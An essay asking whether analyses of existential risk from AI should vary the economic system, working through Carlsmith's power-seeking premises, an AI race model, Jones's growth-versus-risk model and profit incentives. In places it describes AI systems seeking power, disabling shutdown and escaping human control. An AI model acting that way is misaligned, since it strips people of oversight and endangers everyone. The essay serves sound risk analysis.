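# Should analyses of existential risk from AI treat the economic system as a variable?

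## What would it mean to treat the economic system as a variable?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could be a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dictatorship that never ends. Supervolcanoes pose an existential risk, nuclear war may, and a growing body of research adds artificial intelligence to the list. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces concern about AI from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate humanity, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

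Most of that research relies on two ideas. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom combined them in a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so even without malice the machine takes the resources and removes the people.

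The story leaves out who owns the paperclip factory, who paid for the machine and why they turned it on before it was safe. Some critics think those are the important questions. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI is more dangerous when people develop it in an economy whose goal is endless growth. They write from post-growth economics, a school that would aim to meet needs within environmental limits instead of raising GDP. An economic system is the set of rules that settle who owns productive assets, what guides investment and how people share income. Under capitalism, private owners hold most productive assets and run them for profit in competitive markets.

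Mainstream economics describes part of the complaint as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it, like the smoke from a factory. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, treats extinction as the extreme case because most of the people who would lose by it are not yet born and cannot vote, bargain or sue. The lecture models the probability of extinction as a function p(A, D), which rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defences such as alignment research and monitoring. A tends to outgrow D because a company that adds to A gains profit or an edge over its rivals, while much of the benefit of adding to D goes to others, including those rivals.

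### Fixed, parameter, variable

A risk model is an explicit account, in words or numbers, of the steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. The modeller can hold the economy fixed, represent some feature of it as a parameter with a numerical value, or treat the economic system as a variable and change it to compare outcomes.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has built a powerful AI system that may contain a dangerous flaw. With no testing, there is an 8% chance that the company releases the system with the flaw, and each month of testing halves that chance. If that happens, the flaw does $100 billion of damage, and the company is legally required to pay $10 billion of that. The other $90 billion is an externality. Each month of delay costs the company $150 million in lost sales.

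An analyst who holds the economy fixed notes that companies like this one test for two months, and halves 8% twice to get a risk of 2%. She will recommend technical changes, such as better tests.

If she makes the cost of delay a parameter, she can explain why the company waits two months. The second month cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, which saves the company 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, more than the month's delay costs. A third month would save only $100 million, less than it would cost. She can also vary the cost of delay. If fiercer competition raises it to $300 million a month, the company stops after one month and the risk is 4%.

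To treat the economic system as a variable, she has to change the rules. Suppose a public body owns the AI system and counts the whole $100 billion as its own loss. With the cost of delay still at $150 million a month, it tests for five months and the risk falls to 0.25%. But a public body may not be this patient. If it answers to a government that fears a rival state and puts the cost of a month's delay at $3 billion, it stops testing after one month. The risk is then 4%, twice the risk under the private company.

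Published work contains examples of the middle option. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard of extinction at any moment rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, roughly m = a + b log C, where b sets how fast the hazard grows as the world gets richer. The study also discusses a formula from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in which spending on "safety goods" lowers the hazard. There, people notice the growing danger and buy more safety, and the risk eventually falls unless something such as a lack of coordination stops them. Consumption and safety spending alone do not determine whether people can coordinate. An economic system would matter here because coordination also depends heavily on who owns what and who competes with whom.

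O'Neill and colleagues vary the economic system by comparing a growth economy with a post-growth one, but their comparison is qualitative. They name two existing computer models, EUROGREEN and COMPASS, that could run AI scenarios. Those models have variables for social and environmental outcomes, which still fall short of an estimate of extinction risk.

### The match and the oxygen

Analysts often hold the economy fixed for the same reason that fire investigators take oxygen for granted. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs both the match and oxygen, but the investigator names the match as the cause.

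The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré built a theory around cases like this in their book *Causation in the Law*. As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they hold that people single out as a cause either a voluntary act or something abnormal for the setting, and treat everything else the fire needed as a mere condition. If the fire were in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, the oxygen would be the cause. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* draws on experimental psychology and finds that people do reason by both principles.

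Someone who studies AI companies may think that profit and competition don't explain why an AI system behaves well or badly, because they are present in both cases.

Lipton thinks the appeal to abnormality is a mistake, and his correction matters more for AI than the original theory does. Hart and Honoré discuss a famine in India that the peasant blames on drought and the world food authority blames on the government's failure to build up reserves. Lipton points out that both explanations would be good even if droughts and a lack of reserves were normal, because the peasant and the authority are making different comparisons. The drought explains why famine came this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it came to India and not to countries that had them.

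The same goes for AI. If one system deceived its users and another from the same company did not, the difference probably comes from training, since the company's incentives were the same both times. But incentives explain why the company in the example tested for two months when a patient public body would have taken five. Both explanations can be right, but a researcher who compares only systems built under the same economic rules will not identify those rules as a cause, however much they contribute.

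Lipton also requires a cause to make its effect more likely, which is awkward for the critics. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then hits a lorry at an intersection. Had he never sped, he would have reached the intersection at another time and missed the lorry. But the speeding did not make a collision more likely, so nobody would call it the cause. Similarly, capitalism might only bring superintelligence forward by twenty years, without changing the chance of disaster. The critics need to show that it also raises that chance, for instance because companies are still rushing when they build superintelligence and have no time to test it.

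Some philosophers doubt that there is an objective difference between causes and conditions. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee discuss scientists on Venus who watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is rare, so the Venusians would blame the oxygen rather than the lightning. David Lewis, who developed one of the best-known analyses of causation, dismissed such choices as "invidious discrimination" and counted everything the fire depended on as one of its causes.

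Ordinary people single out some causes over others anyway, partly on moral grounds. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Bebb and Beebee describe, 18 students read about a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. Later the receptionist needs a pen and has none. The students tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, though the shortage depended equally on both. The sample was tiny, but many later experiments have found the same effect. If it carries over to AI, people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the cause. Those who regard profit-seeking as wrong will tend to name it as the cause, and those who regard it as legitimate will tend to see it as background.

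Christopher Hitchcock, another philosopher whom Bebb and Beebee cite, defends being selective on practical grounds, holding that picking out causes helps people find where a feasible intervention would work. That is sensible for a fire brigade. In this debate, however, someone who believes that nobody can change capitalism may treat it as a background condition for that reason alone, and so let a guess about politics decide a question about causes.

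Researchers can still reasonably hold some things fixed. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as working within a "background field", where researchers hold some quantities fixed and study how others, such as weight, hypertension and anxiety, vary together. The findings hold for that field. Whether findings about AI would also hold under a different economic system depends on separability, the claim that researchers can study the technical and economic causes of AI risk one at a time without serious error.

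### Models that start from an assumed future

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. He describes two ways a threat model can handle claims about the future. Its author can argue that the claims are plausible, or can assume them and ask what follows. The second approach gives a conditional threat model.

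Bales makes his argument conditional on the world around AI resembling today's in important respects: many governments and corporations share power, change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip machine does. He argues that in such a world disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms could worsen one another until they amount to an existential catastrophe. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study the ways a mission could plausibly fail without claiming that it will.

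Such a model often includes economic matters without treating the economic system as a variable. Bales counts lower wages and greater inequality among the harms AI may do. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path on which many smaller disruptions weaken markets and democratic institutions until a shock causes a collapse. Both allow for damage to the economy, but Bales leaves the rules by which companies compete roughly as they are. One of his examples of an ordinary future AI agent is a chief executive that promotes shareholder value.

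The overall risk of catastrophe (C) is the sum of P(C | E) × P(E) over every economic system (E) in which people might build advanced AI. A model conditional on today's economy estimates P(C | E) for only one value of E. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't give the risk under any other system, and it isn't the overall risk unless today's system is certain to last.

Problems arise when readers or authors forget the condition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that almost none of 81 academic papers on AI catastrophe mentioned background conditions. They describe forgetting the condition as a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, meaning that an "if" at the start of the argument has become a "when" by the end.

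### Three claims in one

People who say that capitalism is the real AI risk may be asserting any of these, and often assert all of them together:

1. Economic incentives cause some of the risk.
2. A different economic system would lower it.
3. People could bring that system about in time.

O'Neill and colleagues argue explicitly that a growth economy raises existential risk and that the risks would probably be much lower in a post-growth economy. They say far less about timing. They cite a forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive, which stood at 2032 in April 2026, and call for urgent work on the economics of such systems. Their policy roadmap, which includes a job guarantee, resource caps and democratic ownership of companies, has no dates.

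The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who wrote about capitalism in general, kept such claims apart. In *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, he separates the proposition that existing institutions produce much human suffering from the proposition that changing them "in the right way" could reduce it. In *Compass points towards a socialist alternative*, he goes further and judges alternatives by whether they are desirable, viable and achievable, since some desirable alternatives would not work and some workable ones could not be achieved.

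Incentives can cause the risk even if no available alternative would lower it. The company in the testing example stops testing after two months because of what it stands to gain and lose. If a state in an arms race made the decision instead, testing would stop after one month. Some of the incentives would also outlast capitalism. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that governments, too, have reason to let other countries pay for safety. Future generations have no say in today's markets and would have none in a workers' cooperative.

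A new economic system might lower the risk even if the old one's incentives had not caused it. Similarly, a good fire brigade saves houses even when lightning starts the fires.

Even if a post-growth economy would build AI at a quarter of the risk, the change would come too late to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence if it took thirty years and superintelligence took ten. Anyone who claims the change would come in time has to estimate both dates and say what happens in between, when some countries have changed their economies and others have not.

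Doubts about timing are a poor reason to leave the economy out of the model, though. Suppose a new law made the company in the example pay $20 billion of the damage instead of $10 billion. Capitalism would still be in place, but a third month of testing would save the company an expected $200 million, more than the delay costs. The company would therefore test for the extra month, and the risk would fall from 2% to 1%. An analyst who had fixed the testing period at two months could not have found this effect of the law.

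## Do the standard analyses of AI risk hold the economy fixed?

Most academic papers on AI catastrophe hold the economy fixed, according to the review by Bareis and colleagues. But their search left out a good deal of well-known work, and several influential models of AI risk do include economic quantities, such as the number of competing developers or the rate of growth, though not who owns the developers.

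### A review of 81 papers

On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that connected AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 188 distinct results. To be included, a paper had to be in English and mainly about existential risk, with AI in a leading role. The researchers kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the papers in full. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

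One of their three research questions was which background conditions the papers discuss when describing how AI could get out of control. Examples include access to chips and server farms, political institutions and the flow of investment. They report that almost no paper covers such conditions adequately. Most of the papers treat AI as an independent agent that simply keeps getting more capable. None of the papers starts from a financial bubble, a trade war over chips or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands.

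The review names three exceptions. Thorstad argues that progress in AI will run into physical limits and resource shortages, for instance because transistors get harder to make as they shrink. Singler studies the stories people tell about an AI apocalypse. Only Leggett, who likens corporate capitalism to an AI that has escaped control, writes about the economic system itself. Pueyo had already complained, in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), that AI risk researchers do not question that system.

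"Almost no paper" is a judgement, not a count, and the standard seems to have been strict. The review describes a paper by Turchin in which the chance of a breakthrough depends heavily on how many researchers work on AI, and therefore on how much money goes into it, which is an economic condition, though a limited one. The search terms probably biased the result too. A search for "rogue AI" will find papers about how machines behave and miss a paper on market concentration that doesn't use the phrase.

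The larger limit is that the review covers only articles in the two databases. It leaves out books, forum posts and reports from laboratories and research institutes, which dominate the debate according to an earlier survey that Bareis and colleagues cite. They also acknowledge that critics of the field seem to publish elsewhere. So the review, though good evidence about one academic literature, is weak evidence about what risk researchers as a whole take for granted.

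The three researchers also doubt the risk. They regard an out-of-control AI as a "wishful worry", a problem that would be nice to have compared with the real ones, and they want policymakers to attend to present harms. They see the missing economic conditions as a reason to doubt catastrophe, since if AI depends on chips, electricity and patient investors, a shortage of any of these could stop it. O'Neill and colleagues, the post-growth economists, complain of much the same gap but draw the opposite conclusion, because they think the growth economy makes AI more dangerous. Either group could be right about a particular condition. An investment boom brings powerful AI sooner and leaves less time for testing, while a crash would do the reverse. We therefore can't tell whether a paper overestimates or underestimates the risk just because it omits the economy.

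### Six premises and one number for incentives

One of the best-known analyses first appeared as a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them (65%).
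2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to release (40%).
4. Some of the released systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

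The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The second premise looks like the economic one. Halving its probability from 80% to 40% halves the result, from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving any of the other five probabilities would have the same effect, so this calculation cannot show that incentives matter more than, say, the difficulty of alignment.

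The 80% that Carlsmith gives his second premise reflects his doubt about whether the systems that automate advanced tasks will need to plan and to understand power, since collections of specialised tools might do the work just as well. It doesn't measure the profit motive. He assumes strong incentives to automate advanced tasks in general, and he uses "incentive" very broadly: if people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, then there is an incentive to build flammable tables. A state-owned factory would have the same incentive as a private one. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which removes much of the reason for his doubt, but raising the second premise to 100% would lift the product only to 6.4%.

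Profit and competition matter more in the later premises. The third premise requires that a flawed system look attractive enough to release, which depends on what the developer stands to gain. Carlsmith mentions profit, power, prestige and the need to keep up with a competitor. He compares the developer to a company that emits carbon, because most of the harm would fall on others. Each release might add only a little risk, but the risks from many developers could add up to a catastrophe. Competition can also turn into a race in which each developer gives up some safety to avoid falling behind, pushing the others to give up more.

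He also notes that liability, regulation, bad publicity and fear for their own lives give developers reasons to hold back a system they are unsure of. The 65% on the fourth premise reflects his pessimism about international coordination and about making developers bear the costs they impose on others. The remaining 35% rests partly on the idea that companies have strong reasons, including market pressure, to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. In discussing the fifth premise, which concerns whether people could correct such mistakes, he brings in the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Careful developers fall behind when this tax is high and coordination is poor.

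An economic reform might leave the second premise at 80% but make developers more careful. If, to use invented numbers, the third premise fell from 40% to 30%, the fourth from 65% to 45% and the fifth from 40% to 30%, the product would be 2.0%, lower than the 2.6% that comes from halving the second premise. Someone who changes only the premise with "incentives" in it could therefore easily underestimate how much the economy matters.

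Carlsmith's figures don't show how much a real reform would change the probability of each premise, because competition is one of several reasons behind each number and he gives it no separate weight. The figures are also rough. His low and high estimates for the premises produce an overall probability anywhere from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A difference between 2.0% and 2.6% therefore means nothing as a forecast and is useful only for showing where the economy enters the argument.

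In an appendix he restates the case in three premises, partly to check whether the number of steps had skewed the result. Building the systems is possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build (35%), and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The result is again about 5%, but the premise about incentives is gone. The economy still affects the estimate, but only as an unstated part of the other probabilities, where a reader is unlikely to look for it.

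All six premises concern AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith sets aside other kinds of catastrophe, so his estimate excludes scenarios in which AI displaces people from the economy while doing what its buyers want.

### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how much safety competing developers would give up if the first powerful AI were worth a great deal to whoever built it.

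In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

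The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all of them have chosen the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The cut therefore costs ε/*n*.

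Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

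| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger μ, which means that skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less. For five hostile teams that know nothing, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 80% to 60%.

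The researchers found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

Extra teams usually add to the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only a weak team takes risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

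Two of these quantities could stand for features of a market. The number of teams would be the number of competing companies, and enmity would be how much a company loses when another wins. A law that made the winner share its profits would lower *e*. Armstrong and colleagues recommend changes of this sort, such as merging projects and sharing discoveries, though their examples include trust between nations as well as between groups.

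The model doesn't need to specify whether the teams are companies, because the mathematics would be the same for armies or universities. *AI race*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the model fits any technology where the first developer gets most of the benefit and developers can work faster by relaxing their precautions. The entry adds that a race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely, a risk the model doesn't include.

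The model also leaves out customers, workers and bystanders whose losses a team might ignore, and the only drawback of safety is a lower chance of winning. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety, whether it was a private monopoly or a government department. This result is strange to anyone who worries about profit, because a monopolist can still lose sales by waiting, and most of the damage can fall on others. In the earlier example, the company with the flawed AI system stopped testing after two months even though it had no rival in view.

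Carlsmith is wary of reasoning from such models to the real world. He notes that pharmaceutical companies also gain a lot by being first, yet drug safety hasn't generally collapsed, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have kept it above some minimum. The race model could include a minimum too. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested to one of the model's creators that it include a parameter for a government regulator. If a regulator could force every team to keep *s* at 0.9 or above, the risk with five hostile teams would be 10% instead of 80%, even though the teams would want to win just as badly as before. The risk would fall this much without any change to ownership or competition, but the regulator would have to be able to measure *s*.

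### One choice for everybody

In the race model, nobody outside the teams gains anything from AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, wanted to know how much danger the gains could justify. In the simpler of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate *g*, but for every year it runs there is a probability δ that it ends the world. The only choice is *T*, how many years to run it. Consumption per person rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), the chance of survival is *e*^(−δ*T*) (here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity), and society picks the *T* that maximises

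*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*)),

where *u* is the satisfaction a person gets from a given level of consumption. The size of the population multiplies the gains and the losses equally, so it drops out.

The solution is to run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g*/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

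Jones tries a growth rate of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a figure he made up for illustration. The AI should then run until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At γ = 1, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, it takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. At γ = 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and the AI should run for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it should run for 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

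If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

Jones finds an important exception to the caution that comes with a higher γ. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, its benefits are measured in the same units as its dangers, and people might reasonably accept much larger risks.

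Growth is therefore a parameter in this model, and the result is very sensitive to it. The model holds fixed how society decides. Society makes one choice, and everyone gains and loses alike. Economists call the imaginary person who makes such a choice a social planner, and Markus' Academy (2023), a series of online economics lectures, uses that term in its summary of a talk by Jones. In *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a reader who tries some variations grants the assumption that society can decide collectively, but calls it "a big if".

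The formula gives some idea of what could happen without that assumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should leave the AI switched off. But suppose the switch belongs to an owner with average consumption, whose consumption would grow by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 10%. For the owner, *g*/δ is 10 instead of 5. With γ = 1, this owner would run the AI for 20 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction on behalf of people who, by the same formula, would have refused.

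Few owners of AI companies have average consumption, so that result supports the critics less than it seems to. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. An owner who consumes a hundred times the average would value a year of life at 10.6 years of consumption, so they would leave the AI off even for 20% growth. Whether private ownership makes the decision more reckless depends on how rich the owners are and how much richer they expect to get. It also depends on whether a competitor could deploy AI first, which can't happen in a model with one switch.

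Jones also treats the yearly risk as something society can accept or refuse but not reduce. He considers spending to reduce the risk in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, which *The Economics of p(doom)* cites.

### Firms that bear only part of the damage

A private owner can also ignore harm to other people. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how easily an analysis can omit this harm. In the standard theory of rational choice, which economics shares with much of AI research, a person picks the action *L* that maximises expected utility, E[*U*(*L*)]. This implicitly assumes that there are no externalities. To include them, the person would have to maximise E[*U*(*L*) − *C*(*L*)], where *C* is the cost to others, which is a much harder problem. Naudé also notes that economists had mostly neglected existential risk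 from AI. He considers the risk science fiction, but thinks economists should study it anyway.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, focuses on the harm that adopting a technology can do to others. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can adopt a new technology such as generative AI. The technology raises productivity but may turn out to do serious damage through misuse, and society learns how dangerous it is only over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later, because it is easier to change course while few industries depend on it.

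They find, counterintuitively, that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity. The more productive the technology becomes, the more harm it can do, so there is more to gain from learning about the risk before adopting it.

Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that private firms bear only some of the costs of misuse, so they have an incentive to adopt AI sooner than is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough to correct this. Quartz reports that they instead suggest combining a tax with rules that restrict AI to low-risk sectors until people know more about it.

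In Jones's model a single planner decides, so any danger to society is one it has chosen to accept, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model private firms decide, and society can end up running a risk it would have turned down. The second model is closer to how companies release AI today, and it gives critics the explicit comparison they need between what markets do and what would be better.

It is less than a comparison of economic systems, however, because the planner in such models is only a benchmark. The planner knows whatever there is to know, cares about everyone and has no rivals. No socialist ministry or workers' cooperative fits that description, and in the earlier example the public body that feared a rival state stopped testing sooner than the private company did. The gap between the market and the planner is the most that a better arrangement could gain, but it doesn't measure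 how much any real arrangement would gain.

The model also suits dangers like fraud and cyberattacks better than it suits extinction. Society can learn from fraud or cyberattacks in one sector before it lets the technology into the next. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, though society might learn from smaller failures that come first.

Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks* (2021) reported Acemoglu's concern that capitalism is ill-suited to ensuring that people share AI's benefits and limit its risks. His example was the oil and gas industry, which kept receiving subsidies for decades after its companies knew they were changing the climate. That is a judgement about a whole economic system, whereas his paper with Lensman supports a narrower claim about firms that do not pay for the harm they cause. In the paper's model, a good enough mix of taxes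 and sector rules could fix the problem and leave the firms in private hands.

### Competition in recent surveys of the risk

Surveys of AI risk now mention competition routinely, though not always as a cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), part of a textbook on AI safety, sorts risks into three categories by what is mainly responsible: people in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and the way AI combines with the rest of society in systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. It lists competitive pressure and corporate indifference to known dangers separately as "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, failures of coordination and the unpredictability of AI, because they make every kind of risk more likely and more severe.

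Grey and Segerie treat the misaligned system as a cause of risk and competition as a background condition that amplifies it. They chose their categories to help people see where to intervene, and an amplifier that acts on every risk at once seems a good place to do so. If competition doubled all three kinds of risk, ending it would halve the total. Solving misalignment completely would achieve as much only if misalignment made up at least half of the total. The textbook has no figure for how much competition amplifies risk, so readers can't tell from it whether ending competition or solving misalignment would help more.

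Grey and Segerie also describe a scheme from MIT researchers, who have collected more than 1,600 documented AI risks. The scheme sorts risks by who causes them (humans or AI), when they arise (before or after release) and whether anyone intended them. A terrorist, an engineer who makes a mistake and a company that rushes out a flawed system to beat a competitor would all come under "human". They would differ in intention, but none of the three headings covers what the company stood to gain.

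*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives competition a more prominent place. It lists four pathways to catastrophe: misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful use by people, organisational failure and "competitive deployment". Companies under pressure to release a system can thus start a disaster as well as worsen one. Different pathways may need different safeguards, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that organisational and competitive failures may depend more on incentives and release decisions than on how autonomous the AI is.

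They put no number on any pathway, arguing that the quantities have no agreed units. They define a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor and restrain them. The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Australian Treasury's model of capability and defences is similar, but the lecture traced the gap to what companies gain from each, while the definition of *G* doesn't explain why the gap arises. The definition is consistent with safety research simply being harder, or with nobody wanting to pay for it.

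### Which features are fixed, and which can change

Sorted by the distinction between fixed features, parameters and variables, the economy appears in these analyses as follows:

| Analysis | Fixed | Parameters | Nearest thing to a change of economic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Strong incentives to automate advanced tasks | 80% for incentives to build systems that plan; competition has no number of its own | None |
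| Armstrong and colleagues | The prize for winning; who owns the teams | Number of teams, enmity, importance of skill | Merging teams or reducing enmity |
| Jones | One decision for everyone, with equal gains | Growth rate, yearly risk, taste for extra consumption | None |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Private firms choose when to adopt | Growth rate, size of the damage | Comparing firms with a social planner; regulation |
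| Grey and Segerie | – | None; competition is an amplifier of unknown size | None |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | – | None; competition is a pathway without a probability | None |

The complaint that risk researchers ignore the economy is therefore too broad. The analyses include competition, growth and externalities, and quantify some of them. But none of these analyses examines how the risk would change if the developers had different owners.

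Adjusting one existing parameter is not enough, because a real reform would change several things at once. If a law merged five hostile developers into two, the risk of disaster in the race model would fall from 80% to 50%, with μ at 1 and no team aware of anyone's capability. A merger into a single developer would bring it to zero. But these mergers would also leave one or two developers in control of the most powerful technology in the world, and Grey and Segerie count the concentration of power among the systemic risks and a permanent totalitarian regime among the existential ones. An analyst who changed only the number of teams would count the reduction in race risk but miss the added risk from concentrated power.

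## How could the pursuit of profit and growth make AI more dangerous?

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI has an "economic alignment problem" as well as a technical one. They reason that if an economy doesn't serve human wellbeing, the AI systems people build within it are unlikely to serve it either. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely sums up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

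Neither statement explains how a company's pursuit of profit could lead to extinction, but the critics' writings contain four mechanisms that might connect the two. A company can ignore harms that fall on others. Competition can make caution too expensive. Buyers may pay most for the kind of AI that is hardest to control. Companies can also spend their profits on influencing the rules. Each mechanism depends on conditions that may not hold.

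### Most of the loss falls on other people

Lovely writes that companies pursuing riches are imposing risks on everyone else without their consent. The obvious reply is that AI executives would die along with the rest of us. Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI at Meta, said in a debate about extinction: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

A hypothetical example shows why self-preservation may not stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system. Suppose the system would add $50 billion to the value of a $500 billion company and bring its customers $500 billion in benefits. The 10,000 people who own and run the company value their own lives at $10 million each, or $100 billion in all. If the system killed everyone, they would lose their lives and the company, worth $600 billion together. Releasing the system is worth it to them if the chance of extinction is below 50/600, or about 1 in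 12.

If the world's 8 billion people value their lives at only $1 million each, extinction would cost humanity $8,000 trillion, and the combined gain of $550 billion would justify a risk of at most about 1 in 14,500. At any risk between that and 1 in 12, the company would release a system that humanity as a whole should refuse. Real executives would surely want more than a proportional reward for accepting a 1 in 12 chance of death, so their true limit would be lower, but it would have to be more than a thousand times lower to match everyone else's.

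Liability law works badly here because this company could pay for only a tenth of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster before it went bankrupt, and after extinction there would be no courts. Regulators would have to step in before the release.

The mechanism only works if the people in charge receive a much larger share of the gain than of the loss, and neither conscience nor regulation corrects the imbalance. The gain can be something other than money. A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the heads of these labs expect AI to make money obsolete and seek profit mainly to raise funds, though their investors then press for more profit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has called the creation of superintelligence the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. A scientist in a government laboratory could take a terrible risk for that kind of glory, so the externality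 doesn't require private ownership.

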